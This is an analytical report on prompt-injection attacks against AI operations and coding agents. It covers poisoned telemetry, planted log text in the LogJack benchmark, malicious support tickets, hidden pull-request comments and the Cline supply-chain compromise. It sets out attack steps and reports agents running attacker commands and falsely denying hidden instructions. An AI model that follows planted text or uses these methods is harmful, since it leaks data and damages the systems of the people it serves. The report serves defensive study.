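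The agents often did more than repeat the planted text. In the SocialNet example, the text blamed the web server but didn't give its version. The agent looked up the exact distribution and version and included them in its diagnosis. Other reports named the affected services, cited logs from more than one component, or advised engineers to test the change before using it in production.

The researchers describe this as the agent's attempt to put the incident in context. A likely explanation is that the agent was doing its normal job. A useful incident report names the faulty component and describes its condition, and the agent has tools for finding such facts. Once the agent has accepted the false cause, it gathers facts about it for the report, much as it would for a real one.

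Correct details in the agent's report make its diagnosis harder for a person to reject. An engineer who receives the report at three in the morning might check the version number, find that it is correct, and conclude that the agent has investigated properly. But the version number shows only which software is running, not whether that software caused the errors. An outsider could not have known some of these details, so the report looks even less like an outsider's work.

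Pasquini and colleagues argue that the added detail makes the harmful remedy more likely to pass review by a person or by another language model. They didn't test this on engineers, so their results don't show how often it would happen. The argument is still convincing, and it matters for any product in which a person approves the agent's changes. A reviewer would do better to check where the claim about the cause came from than to rely on how detailed the report is. If the only source is a username or a browser name in an error log, the correct details elsewhere in the report don't support the claim.

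### Replacing outsiders' words with labels

The researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent reads it. It doesn't judge whether the text is harmful, so an attacker gains nothing from better wording.

The AIOpsShield defence must be set up before the company starts using the agent. During set-up, it runs the same crawler and fuzzer as the attack, but sends a harmless, unique string, called a *canary*, instead of the planted text. It then searches all logs, metrics and traces for the canary, including copies that are capitalised differently or encoded in base64. Any field that contains the canary is tainted.

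AIOpsShield then creates a template for each kind of tainted entry, marking which parts are fixed, which vary and which an outsider controls. Ordinary software can derive the template for strictly structured data, but for looser log messages, a language model writes a pattern that matches the entry. Real attackers will use characters that the canary doesn't contain, so the model works from five versions of each entry, with different random strings in place of the canary. Software checks that the pattern matches all five, and the model tries again if it doesn't. The researchers still can't guarantee that every pattern is correct, and recommend that a person check them too.

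Once the agent is in use, AIOpsShield checks everything the agent's tools return. When an entry matches a template, AIOpsShield replaces the tainted parts with neutral labels. In the shop, a log entry about a failed login might contain a long sentence in place of the username, but the agent would see only "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one supposed user caused 200 errors. The original logs remain unchanged, so engineers can still read them in full.

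The set-up phase produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. The researchers then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded, because AIOpsShield had replaced every planted text before it reached the agent.

Pandey and Bhujang tried a weaker way of cleaning logs. They removed words that looked like part of an injection and told the model that field values were data. False claims of authority still worked in 22 per cent of malicious entries. AIOpsShield's approach seems better for operations work, because a calm sentence about software versions contains no suspicious words to remove.

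### Does the defence rest on sound assumptions?

The researchers base AIOpsShield on three claims about telemetry: a company can list every kind of entry in advance, the entries have enough structure for software to separate their parts, and an agent can do its job without text written by outsiders. Koetzle and Pasquini consider the first two straightforward to verify, but verifying them in a real company may take more work.

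The defence can mask a field only if the set-up phase finds it, and an entry that matches no template reaches the agent unchanged. The crawler might miss a page that only paying customers can open, or an error that appears only when the payment provider is down. Developers also add log messages when they update an application, so existing templates may not cover the new version. The shop would have to repeat the set-up after each release, which it could do as part of its usual testing.

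The researchers reply that defenders have an advantage because they can read the application's code and add anything the crawler missed. This is a good point for most companies, but the imaginary shop publishes its website's code, so an attacker can read it too and needs to find only one tainted field that the defender missed.

The perfect result in the experiments is weak evidence of coverage, because the set-up phase and the attack used the same crawler and fuzzer, so the defence was likely to find the fields that the attack would use. In a better test, a separate team that knows how AIOpsShield works would look for fields it had missed. The attack also didn't adapt to the target's responses, although the researchers say that the community version of AIOpsDoom includes more adaptive logic. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the result as evidence that cleaning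 telemetry blocks these attacks without hurting normal performance. That is true of the attacks tested, but it may not be true of an attacker who is trying to get round the defence.

Separating the parts of an entry worked for every tainted entry in the three test applications. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that other applications may produce entries with no structure a template can capture. For example, a shop's developer might write a customer's whole message into the log, followed by whatever the program was doing at the time. The shop could fix this by changing how it writes that entry, but only if someone notices the problem first.

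To test whether an agent can still work without outsiders' text, the researchers ran Flash with GPT-4.1 on 12 tasks, three times each, with no attack under way. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. This is encouraging, but the test was narrow. The agent failed every run of five tasks with or without AIOpsShield, so those tasks could not show any loss in performance. All 12 tasks involved either a wrong port number in the configuration or a missing database user, and neither fault has much to do with what visitors type.

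Some faults do depend on what visitors type. Suppose the shop's checkout fails whenever a customer's surname contains an apostrophe. An engineer who saw O'Brien, O'Neill and D'Angelo in the error log would soon guess the cause. An agent behind AIOpsShield would see only three numbered labels in place of the names. It could report that certain customers trigger the error, but a person would have to look at the original log to find out why. This limitation seems acceptable for most companies, as long as the agent can hand such cases to an engineer.

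Masking does more harm in security work, where agents read logs to find break-ins. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the fields an attacker writes are often the evidence of the attack. A request that tries to extract data from a database looks suspicious because of what it contains, so masking its content would hide the evidence the agent needs. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work against security agents as well, but their defence would probably not transfer as easily.

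### False numbers and tampering from inside

AIOpsShield removes text, but an attacker can also mislead an agent with numbers. A visitor who sends thousands of bad requests raises the error count, and the count is correct. The agent will still start, and it might respond badly, for instance by adding servers that the shop has to pay for but doesn't need.

An attacker who already controls part of the system can also falsify its measurements. If one of the shop's servers falsely reports that its memory is almost full, the agent may restart a healthy service. Replacing text written by outsiders does not prevent this, because the report contains none. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attacker of this kind, who changes some measurements by amounts small enough to look plausible.

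*HunterAgent* (2026) measures the effect of false records on an agent that reconstructs break-ins. The attacker added forged records of network connections, equal to 5 per cent of a machine's daily total. The agent's precision, the share of its findings that were correct, fell from 90.4 to 81.7 per cent. Comparing several independent sources of telemetry limited the damage. The shop's agent could similarly check a server's memory report against how long customers wait for a page, which is harder to falsify from one compromised server.

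AIOpsShield also covers only telemetry. Pasquini and colleagues say that it cannot stop an attacker who poisons the agent's other sources or adds a malicious tool to those the agent uses. A customer's ticket is a similar problem even if nobody has tampered with it, because the shop can't replace the complaint with a numbered label and still expect the agent to deal with it.

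## How well models and filters recognise planted instructions

The shop can't mask a customer's complaint, so its agent has to read text that a stranger may have written to mislead it. The model might recognise planted instructions and ignore them, or a filter might catch them before the model reads them. The best current models rarely obey a planted instruction on the first attempt. But their results vary widely between settings, and commercial filters have done very badly on logs.

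### Eight models, 32 planted commands

The benchmark *LogJack* consists of 42 texts, such as logs, error reports and software build output, stored in real AWS resources. Ten are harmless controls, and the other 32 each contain a command that the surrounding text presents as a fix. Depending on the text, the command would give an account wider permissions, copy data out, change the configuration, create new resources, or download and run the attacker's program. A few texts openly claim to override the system, but many imitate ordinary operational writing and cite invented runbook numbers.

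In April 2026, eight models each played a debugging assistant with tools for reading these resources and running commands. The test software intercepted the commands before they took effect and ended a trial at the first dangerous command. Each model was tested under three prompts. The "active" prompt allowed the assistant to investigate and fix issues, the "passive" prompt told it to report findings without executing fixes, and the "encouraged" prompt told it to execute a fix as soon as it identified one. Five trials per text gave 160 attack trials for each combination of model and prompt.

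The table shows results under the active prompt, except in the third column.

| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | The same, under the passive prompt | Ran any dangerous command | Flagged the injection | Ran a dangerous command on harmless controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 2% |
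| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% |

The model and the prompt both matter a great deal. Telling the agent not to execute fixes stopped nearly all the attacks on every model except Llama. A company that only wants a diagnosis should include that instruction, but it should also withhold write access, which works even if the model ignores the instruction.

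The encouraged prompt had a less consistent effect. Six of the planted commands would have run an attacker's program. GPT-4o ran these in 22 of 30 trials under the active prompt and 28 under the encouraged one. Llama's count fell from 29 to 19, which is hard to explain. Neither Claude model ran any of the six under any prompt.

As with false diagnoses, plausible wording worked best. In all five trials, GPT-4o did not follow a text that claimed to override the system, but it ran the planted command in all five trials with another text that cited a made-up procedure number. Devstral justified running that command by writing that the logs documented the resolution.

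### Noticing an attack without resisting it

Sonnet 4.6 flagged an injection in 115 of its 160 trials and never ran a planted command. But in 31 of the 160 trials (19.4 per cent), it ran a dangerous command that it had composed itself. It ran no dangerous commands in 50 harmless control trials, so the planted text probably influenced it, even though it didn't follow the text's instructions. An agent can correctly report that a log entry looks malicious and still accept the entry's claim that something is wrong with the permissions.

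In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a text as suspicious and removed an address from the planted command that would have received data, but still ran the rest, which changed a production setting. The main score excludes this case because it counts only commands that match the planted one word for word.

Some agents are risky even without an attacker. In the control trials, which used harmless texts, Llama ran dangerous commands 44 per cent of the time. Some of these texts were reports of incidents that engineers had already resolved. Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 18 per cent of control trials, slightly more often than in its attack trials. Of the 25 dangerous commands Opus ran in the attack trials, 14 were the attacker's, so the attack mainly changed which dangerous commands it ran. Under the passive prompt, no model ran a dangerous command in a control trial.

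These figures call for some caution. *LogJack* is the work of one researcher, who wrote all the texts by hand and judged their difficulty. The scoring software identified dangerous commands by matching unvalidated patterns, so it could count a reasonable permission change as dangerous. The experiment did not test production agents, which may have more limited tools.

The published margins of error are probably too small as well. For Sonnet 4.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval for running a planted command is zero to 2.3 per cent, assuming 160 independent trials. But the trials were 32 texts repeated five times, and a model may well treat the same text the same way each time, as GPT-4o did with the two described above. If only the 32 texts count as independent, the upper limit rises to about 11 per cent. The contrast between Sonnet and Llama still holds, but zero successes is weaker evidence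 of immunity than the narrow published interval makes it seem.

### Why filters missed text in logs

In the same experiment, everything the agents read also went through commercial and open-source filters, which recorded their results without blocking anything. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 attacks, a text openly presented as overriding the system. Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI also caught one, and wrongly flagged a harmless control. AWS's filter did not inspect the results of tool calls, so it could not catch any of the attacks.

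*LogJack* reports that the filters caught the same planted sentences when they arrived without log formatting. It attributes the difference to developers training such classifiers on direct phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Timestamps, service names and error codes make a planted sentence look like part of a normal record, and a runbook number adds to the effect. The experiment didn't vary these elements one at a time, so it can't show which matters most.

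Better training might fix part of this, but honest error messages often recommend commands too. A program that can't find a component may print the exact command to install it, and an attacker can write the same kind of message with a different component in it. The attacker's message is malicious because of who wrote it, which a filter can't determine from the words alone. A filter strict enough to catch every recommended command would also remove useful advice. George Chalhoub of University College London, quoted by Fortune (2025), describes the general problem as one that "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

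Filters can do better in a setting that their developers have prepared for. Anthropic tested its browser agent with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. Without safeguards, 8.0 per cent of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. An older set of safeguards reduced this only to 7.6 per cent, but an improved set reduced it to 1.4 per cent. A filter built for operations logs might achieve a similar improvement, even though general-purpose filters have had poor results. Those poor results show that a company shouldn't count a filter as protection until it has tested the filter on its own logs.

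### Summaries are easier to distort than labels

Summarising was the task most vulnerable to planted text in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment on assistants for security analysts, even though an agent that only writes summaries can't run a command. GPT-4o mini labelled log entries as harmless or malicious, summarised them, and recommended a response. The researchers tested each task with four kinds of planted text and four levels of protection, using 120 malicious entries for every combination.

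The most effective text imitated the end of the log and added a false verdict that the activity was harmless. When the model had no special protection, this text made 96 per cent of its summaries leave out the attack, play it down or conclude that nobody needed to act. The rate fell to 27 per cent when suspicious words were removed, and to 38 per cent when the model was limited to prepared templates. The same kind of text made the unprotected model label only 17 per cent of malicious entries as harmless.

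Planted text that looked like encoded data distorted none of the summaries, so the model could evidently summarise the attacks correctly when the added text had no effect on it. This partly answers the objection that a small model might leave attacks out of its summaries even without planted text.

Writing a summary involves more choices than assigning a label, because the model must select what to mention and how much weight to give it. Distortion is also harder to spot in a summary. When the false verdict distorted the unprotected model's summaries, they almost never contained the explicit label "benign", so software searching for that label would have missed nearly all of them.

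The model's recommendations were less vulnerable, but a wrong one may do more damage. Without protection, planted text led the model to recommend no action on up to 39 per cent of real attacks. Even when limited to three prepared answers, the model recommended no action on 20 per cent when the text was falsely attributed to a security administrator.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier research. It predicted that direct orders to ignore instructions would succeed 92 per cent of the time in the unprotected labelling task, but they never succeeded against the real model. Attacks that worked two years ago are therefore a poor guide to what works now, and a company's tests can go out of date too.

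The experiment used synthetic logs and one small, inexpensive model, so larger models would probably produce fewer distorted summaries. The result still matters for operations agents that wait for approval, because the engineer who approves a change relies on the agent's summary. If planted text causes the agent to omit evidence of an attack, the engineer may approve the change without knowing about the attack.

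### How much newer models have improved

Developers now publish *system cards*, documents that describe how they tested a model before release, including how well it resisted planted instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05 per cent of direct attacks by a user but 3.77 per cent of indirect ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the failure rate for indirect attacks fell to 0.21 per cent with the next flagship model.

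Tests with attacks from outside the company give higher figures. The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to manipulate AI models, and it reuses the successful attacks as a benchmark. OpenAI estimates from 1,810 of these attacks that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5 per cent of cases against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

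Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, did better on a Gray Swan benchmark. Its system card, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), reports an attack success rate of 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15. But the card gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 20.0 per cent, while OpenAI reports 27.0 per cent, so the two companies evidently used different attacks or settings. Opus 5's 2.0 per cent and Astra's 8.5 per cent therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe.

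Gray Swan has since published its own comparison, which avoids this problem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, 2.3 and 2.5 per cent within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3 per cent. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 64.7 per cent, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which companies can download and run themselves. A company that chooses such a model to keep its logs in-house might end up with an agent that strangers can easily manipulate.

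A model's low attack success rate in one setting is also a poor guide to its rate in another. Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command in *LogJack*, but VentureBeat reports that 50.7 per cent of individual attempts against it succeeded in Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards. VentureBeat also reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. This gap is much smaller in newer models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 5.

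These benchmarks may not capture a further risk for operations agents. OpenAI defines an indirect attack as one that tries to redirect an agent beyond the user's request, and Gray Swan's scenarios involve actions such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. A model could resist nearly all of these attacks and still accept a false diagnosis like those in AIOpsDoom, because the diagnosis looks like part of its task. Testing this would require repeating the telemetry experiments with current models.

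### Attackers who change their approach

Most of these tests replay a fixed collection of attacks. A real attacker can be *adaptive*, which means observing how the target responds and changing the text until the attack works. *LogJack* cites a 2025 paper by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated all eight defences tested.

Tests using fixed scenarios and tests using targeted attacks can give very different results. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts a recent example. Anthropic commissioned a test of the automatic safety check in Claude Code, its programming agent, and no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios with ten runs each. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that succeeded about 60 to 80 per cent of the time. His sample was small, so the exact rate is uncertain, but even one reliable attack shows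 that the earlier result was weak evidence about attacks outside the 72 scenarios.

Developers have responded by automating attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find weaknesses in OpenAI's other models, partly because the latest ones had already reached top scores on the usual robustness tests. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Astra to resist GPT-Red's attacks. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it makes the internal failure rate of 0.21 per cent less informative, because that figure comes from GPT-Red's own evaluations. Gray Swan's attacks are a better test of whether the training carries over to attackers that weren't used in it.

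People who attack models for prizes are improving too. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told reporters that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 157,308 successes in 5.7 million competition attempts, or 2.8 per cent. This figure isn't a rate for planted instructions alone, because the competitions also include attempts to make models break their own safety rules. Skill seems to matter a great deal, as only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success, so the average understates what a skilled attacker can do.

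PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims that newly generated attacks succeed against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor is an AI security company with a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses. It also calls its benchmark the only known one to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's figure of 2.5 per cent. The broader claim is still plausible. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

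### When attempts cost nothing

A failure rate of 0.2 per cent per attempt, the figure for Opus 5, would be excellent if attackers had only one chance. But a visitor to the shop can send bad requests for free. Suppose these requests start the agent ten times a day for a month, and each investigation gives the attacker one attempt. If the 300 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

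1 − (1 − 0.002)³⁰⁰ ≈ 45%.

As with the attacks on telemetry, real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates against that older model of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for 100. The calculation for the shop therefore probably overstates the success rate of an attacker who keeps trying similar texts, although an adaptive attacker would succeed more often.

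Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice. If an agent flags 72 per cent of planted texts, as Sonnet 4.6 did in *LogJack*, the chance that it misses all five of five independent attempts is 0.28⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. A flag is useful even from a model that doesn't always resist, if it stops the agent and alerts a person. If the agent only mentions the attempt in the incident report, the attacker can keep trying.

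An attacker can avoid this by trying many companies once each. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent per attempt, planting a text at 1,000 similar shops would produce two successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Each shop would see at most one suspicious entry, and the method suits an attacker who would accept a working foothold at any of them.

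## Misleading an agent through tickets, pull requests and runbooks

Software can't mask the text of a support ticket the way it masks a username in a log, because the ticket exists to give instructions, such as a customer's request that the shop cancel one order and refund another.

Much else that an operations agent reads has the same property. A pull request description explains a change and often includes a request for the reviewer to check something specific. A runbook consists almost entirely of instructions. The agent has to decide which instructions to follow, and it often can't tell from the wording alone. For example, "Send me the delivery address on this account" is a reasonable request from the customer who owns the account but an attempted theft from anyone else.

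### A support ticket and a database key

Supabase provides databases for web and mobile applications. In July 2025, the AI security firm General Analysis showed that a customer's support ticket could lead a developer's coding agent to disclose private data from a Supabase database. The agent, Cursor, reached the database through Supabase's MCP server.

The database had *row-level security*, rules that limit which rows of a table each user can read or change. Pomerium, which sells access-control software, describes three roles in the demonstration. The customer could only create a ticket and add messages to it. A human support worker could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. The developer's agent held a key that bypasses row-level security, so it could run any query on any table.

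Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, summarises the attack, which goes like this:

1. The attacker files a ticket that contains a message for the coding agent, asking it to read a private table of access tokens and add the contents to the ticket.
2. A developer asks the agent to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent reads the attacker's message along with the others.
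4. The agent uses its key to read the private table, then writes the tokens into the ticket as a new message.
5. The attacker opens the ticket and reads them.

Even a persuasive ticket couldn't have made the support worker leak the tokens, because the support role had no access to the table that held them. The attack works because the agent reads text written by someone with far fewer permissions than its own key grants.

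This was a demonstration in a scenario that the researchers set up themselves, although some accounts make it sound like a breach. Pomerium's title calls it a data leak, and Willison repeats the headline that General Analysis chose. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), published in reply that September, states that there had been no reported cases of customers losing data through MCP.

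Supabase also rejects the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security. It correctly notes that the database still enforces the rules and that the server in the demonstration had a more privileged key. But rules that exempt the agent's key can't protect any data from the agent.

Supabase agreed with its critics on the main point. It had wrapped query results in warnings against following any commands in the results, and had checked that even weaker models heeded the warnings. It had also tried classifiers for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase now advises developers never to connect an agent directly to production data and to approve each tool call manually, although it warns that people get tired of approving.

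Developers building an application can follow this advice and use a test database, but a company running an operations agent can't, because the agent has to repair the production system. A test database with invented customers may not show why real orders are failing.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta". An agent can read private data, reads text from untrusted sources, and can send data to an attacker. In the demonstration, Supabase's MCP server provided all three. This kind of data theft requires all three, so a company can prevent it by removing any one of them.

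Willison notes that Supabase's read-only mode would have prevented the leak, because the agent disclosed the tokens by writing them to the database. Supabase is less confident, and calls prompt injection its main concern even in read-only mode. Both positions make sense, because an agent that can also open web pages or send messages could leak data that way, even if it can't write to the database.

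A channel for leaking data is easy to overlook when the agent uses it in its normal work. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes an attack that Elad Meged of Novee Security tested on coding agents in three vendors' own repositories, with the vendors' default settings. The agent takes commands from the bug report in a pull request, gets them approved, runs them, and posts the output in the pull request's discussion. Anthropic's agent disclosed secrets. Meged argues that approving a harmless-looking command and publishing its output were each reasonable, but that combining them caused the leak.

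Anthropic fixed every vulnerability the researcher reported, and each fix helped him find the next one. In the last round, he recovered secrets without any connection to an attacker's server. A company that stops its agent from contacting unknown addresses should therefore also check where the agent's ordinary replies go.

An attacker can also trick an agent with write access into making harmful changes, even if the agent can't see private data or send anything outside the company. For example, the attacker could file a ticket claiming that a firewall rule is causing the shop's checkouts to fail and asking the shop to remove it. If the agent removes the rule, the attacker can reach a server that the rule protected. An attacker who only wants an outage can request a change that causes one, and then needs no further access.

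An agent is open to this kind of attack if it reads untrusted text and has permission to change something. The harmful remedies in the telemetry experiments also worked without the agent sending any data out. A security team that checks only for the lethal trifecta could therefore approve an agent that strangers can use to take the checkout service offline.

### Comments that a reviewer cannot see

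Anyone who opened the ticket in the Supabase demonstration could have read the attacker's instructions, but in a pull request an attacker can hide instructions from people while keeping them visible to the agent.

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code, building software and tracking work. Its pull request descriptions can contain HTML comments, which web browsers don't display. A reviewer who reads the description on the website sees an ordinary summary, but Microsoft's MCP server for Azure DevOps returns the full text, including the comments, to the reviewer's agent.

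The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes how Manifold Security, a company that protects AI agents, tested the flaw, which it disclosed in July 2026. A contributor to one project opened a pull request with a hidden comment, and a reviewer asked an agent to review the pull request. The comment caused the agent to start an automated build in a different project, read a confidential wiki page that the contributor had no right to open, and post the page as a comment on the pull request. Manifold reproduced the attack with GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code.

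The agent had permission for every step. It used delegated access, so it could do whatever the reviewer could do, and reviewers are often more senior than the people whose code they review. This let the contributor do more than their own access allowed, because the agent followed the contributor's text using the reviewer's permissions.

Microsoft already had a defence called *spotlighting*, which puts markers around outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. The MCP server applied it to wiki pages and build logs, but not to pull request descriptions. Manifold found the omission by reading the server's source code, which any attacker could also do.

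Spotlighting would have made the attack harder but not impossible. A simpler defense against hidden comments is to remove them before the agent reads the description. An attacker could still write instructions in visible text, but the reviewer could notice them.

The attack works only if the attacker has permission to contribute to a project, the reviewer has access that the attacker lacks, and the agent can run tools without asking each time. Microsoft called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" and advised customers to limit access to projects and to review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them. Reviewing the changes doesn't help much here, since even a careful reviewer won't see the comment on the web page.

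On 21 July 2026, the vulnerable code was still in place, and The Hacker News found no entry for the flaw in public vulnerability databases. Two weeks later, Microsoft's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server is generally available* (2026) announced a hosted version of the server and a reorganised set of tools for the local one, without mentioning the flaw. Microsoft's list of security articles for Azure DevOps has no post about it either. The reorganisation may have fixed the flaw, but customers have no public confirmation. Manifold tested only the local server, but it attributes the flaw to the server's code rather than to the way agents connect to it. The Hacker News infers from this that the hosted version would be exposed too.

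Nobody has publicly reported an attack that used this flaw, but hidden comments have appeared outside security companies' own tests. Microsoft (2026) found them in an issue (a report filed by a user) on a copy of a large open-source documentation project. An AI agent there answered new issues and could search the project's files and propose changes. Microsoft believes whoever wrote the comments was using the copy to test which instructions work.

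### The compromise of Cline

An attack on Cline, an open-source programming agent, reached real users in February 2026. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers had added a separate AI agent to their GitHub project to sort and answer issues. The second agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and could execute commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into its prompt.

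The security researcher Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection* (2026), explains how one issue could lead to a malicious release:

1. The attacker writes a title that reports a tool error and says the agent must install a helper program before it continues.
2. The triage agent installs the program, which runs the attacker's code.
3. The code replaces files in a *cache*, a store of reusable files that Cline's nightly release job also uses.
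4. The release job loads the altered files, which gives the attacker's code access to the credentials for publishing Cline.
5. The attacker publishes a new version under Cline's name.

Cline's developers had restricted the triage agent's GitHub credential, and the only secret it could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's models. This would have limited the damage if the agent had been properly separated from the release job, but the shared cache connected them. Cline also used different credentials for its nightly test and production versions, but the services that distribute the software accepted either credential for both.

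Khan tried the first two steps on a copy of the project, and the agent installed the program in every test. The agent's model, Claude Opus 4.5, resisted about 95 per cent of single attempts in the benchmark that The Decoder reported. The two results don't contradict each other, because the settings were quite different and Khan doesn't state how many tests he ran. Still, a company that relied on the benchmark would have badly misjudged this agent. Installing a missing tool is a normal part of working on code, much as downgrading a package is a normal repair.

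Khan reported the problem on 1 January and wrote to Cline several more times without getting a useful answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage agent the same day. By then, someone else had probably used the flaw. Cline's release job had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggested altered cache files. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that the attacker had found Khan's test before he published anything.

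Cline then tried to cancel its publishing credentials, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the public registry that distributes its command-line version. It assured Khan on 11 February that every old credential was invalid. On 17 February, an unknown person used the npm credential it had failed to delete to publish version 2.3.0. Anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, another AI agent, without asking for it. The version was available for about eight hours, according to the security advisory that SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cites.

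Someone certainly misused the credential, but how they got it is less clear. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had found. Khan more cautiously calls the triage agent "the most obvious path". The timing and the traces in the release job make his explanation likely, but neither he nor Cline has published proof of the first step.

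The number of victims is also uncertain. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* gives a figure in its title, but Khan's account and Cline's messages to him contain no count. Such estimates can be too high if they are based on downloads, which include those by automated systems and repeat installs of the same version. Cline says its editor extensions, which have many more users, had no unauthorised releases during the period it audited.

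The harm seems to have been small. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), rates the impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. But the attacker could have used the same credential to publish a program that stole passwords from every machine it reached.

### Instructions inside a trusted tool

Users of Cline, a coding agent, received an unwanted program. In a separate incident in July 2025, an attacker modified the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds AWS's coding agent to a popular code editor, to instruct the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

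AWS said in a security bulletin that a GitHub credential in its build system had more permissions than it needed, which let the attacker add code to the extension's public repository. AWS then distributed that code to users in version 1.84. Like the Cline compromise, this was a real attack that reached users' machines. A syntax error, rather than a security control, kept the planted code from running, and AWS said it changed nothing in customers' systems. AWS withdrew the version and released a clean one.

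An attacker who changes a trusted tool can add text to the instructions that the tool passes to the model, so the text doesn't have to look like a log entry or a customer's complaint. Users have little reason to inspect an update from a company they already trust.

MCP servers offer a similar route, because the model relies on each tool's description to learn what the tool does and when to use it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* reports Microsoft's warning that someone could change this description without changing the tool's name or its summary for users. Suppose the shop connects its agent to a monitoring service, and the service's publisher later adds a sentence to a tool's description asking for configuration files with every query. The shop's engineers would still see the same tool name. The shop can reduce this risk by comparing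 descriptions after each update and having someone approve any changes.

### Runbooks and other written procedures

A company wants its agent to follow runbooks, so an attacker who can edit one doesn't need to disguise an instruction. An extra step that turns off a security check "to avoid false alarms" would look like any other step.

The closest published experiment used a README, the file that introduces a software project and explains how to use it. The AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, added a note to a Python library's README that recommended running a script as a routine security check. The script secretly started another program, which the researchers had disguised as a harmless part of the library.

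According to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026), the researchers then asked coding agents to test the library's security, and the agents ran the script. The same text worked on four models across Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In some runs, newer models noticed that the disguised program did not match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. When the researchers asked directly whether the library contained hidden instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both answered no.

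Claude Code had previously caught a cruder instruction, to delete all of a project's code. The README note suggested something that people often do before they submit code, and the agents had instructions to test security. The two instructions differ in much the same way as ordinary injection phrases and false diagnoses in the telemetry experiments.

The experiment applies only to modes in which the agent approves most of its own commands, which users have to turn on. It also involved a stranger's library, whereas a runbook usually comes from a colleague. This probably makes runbooks more dangerous, because a company can't sensibly tell its agent to distrust the company's own procedures, as it can with strangers' documents. Even an invented procedure number misled GPT-4o in *LogJack*.

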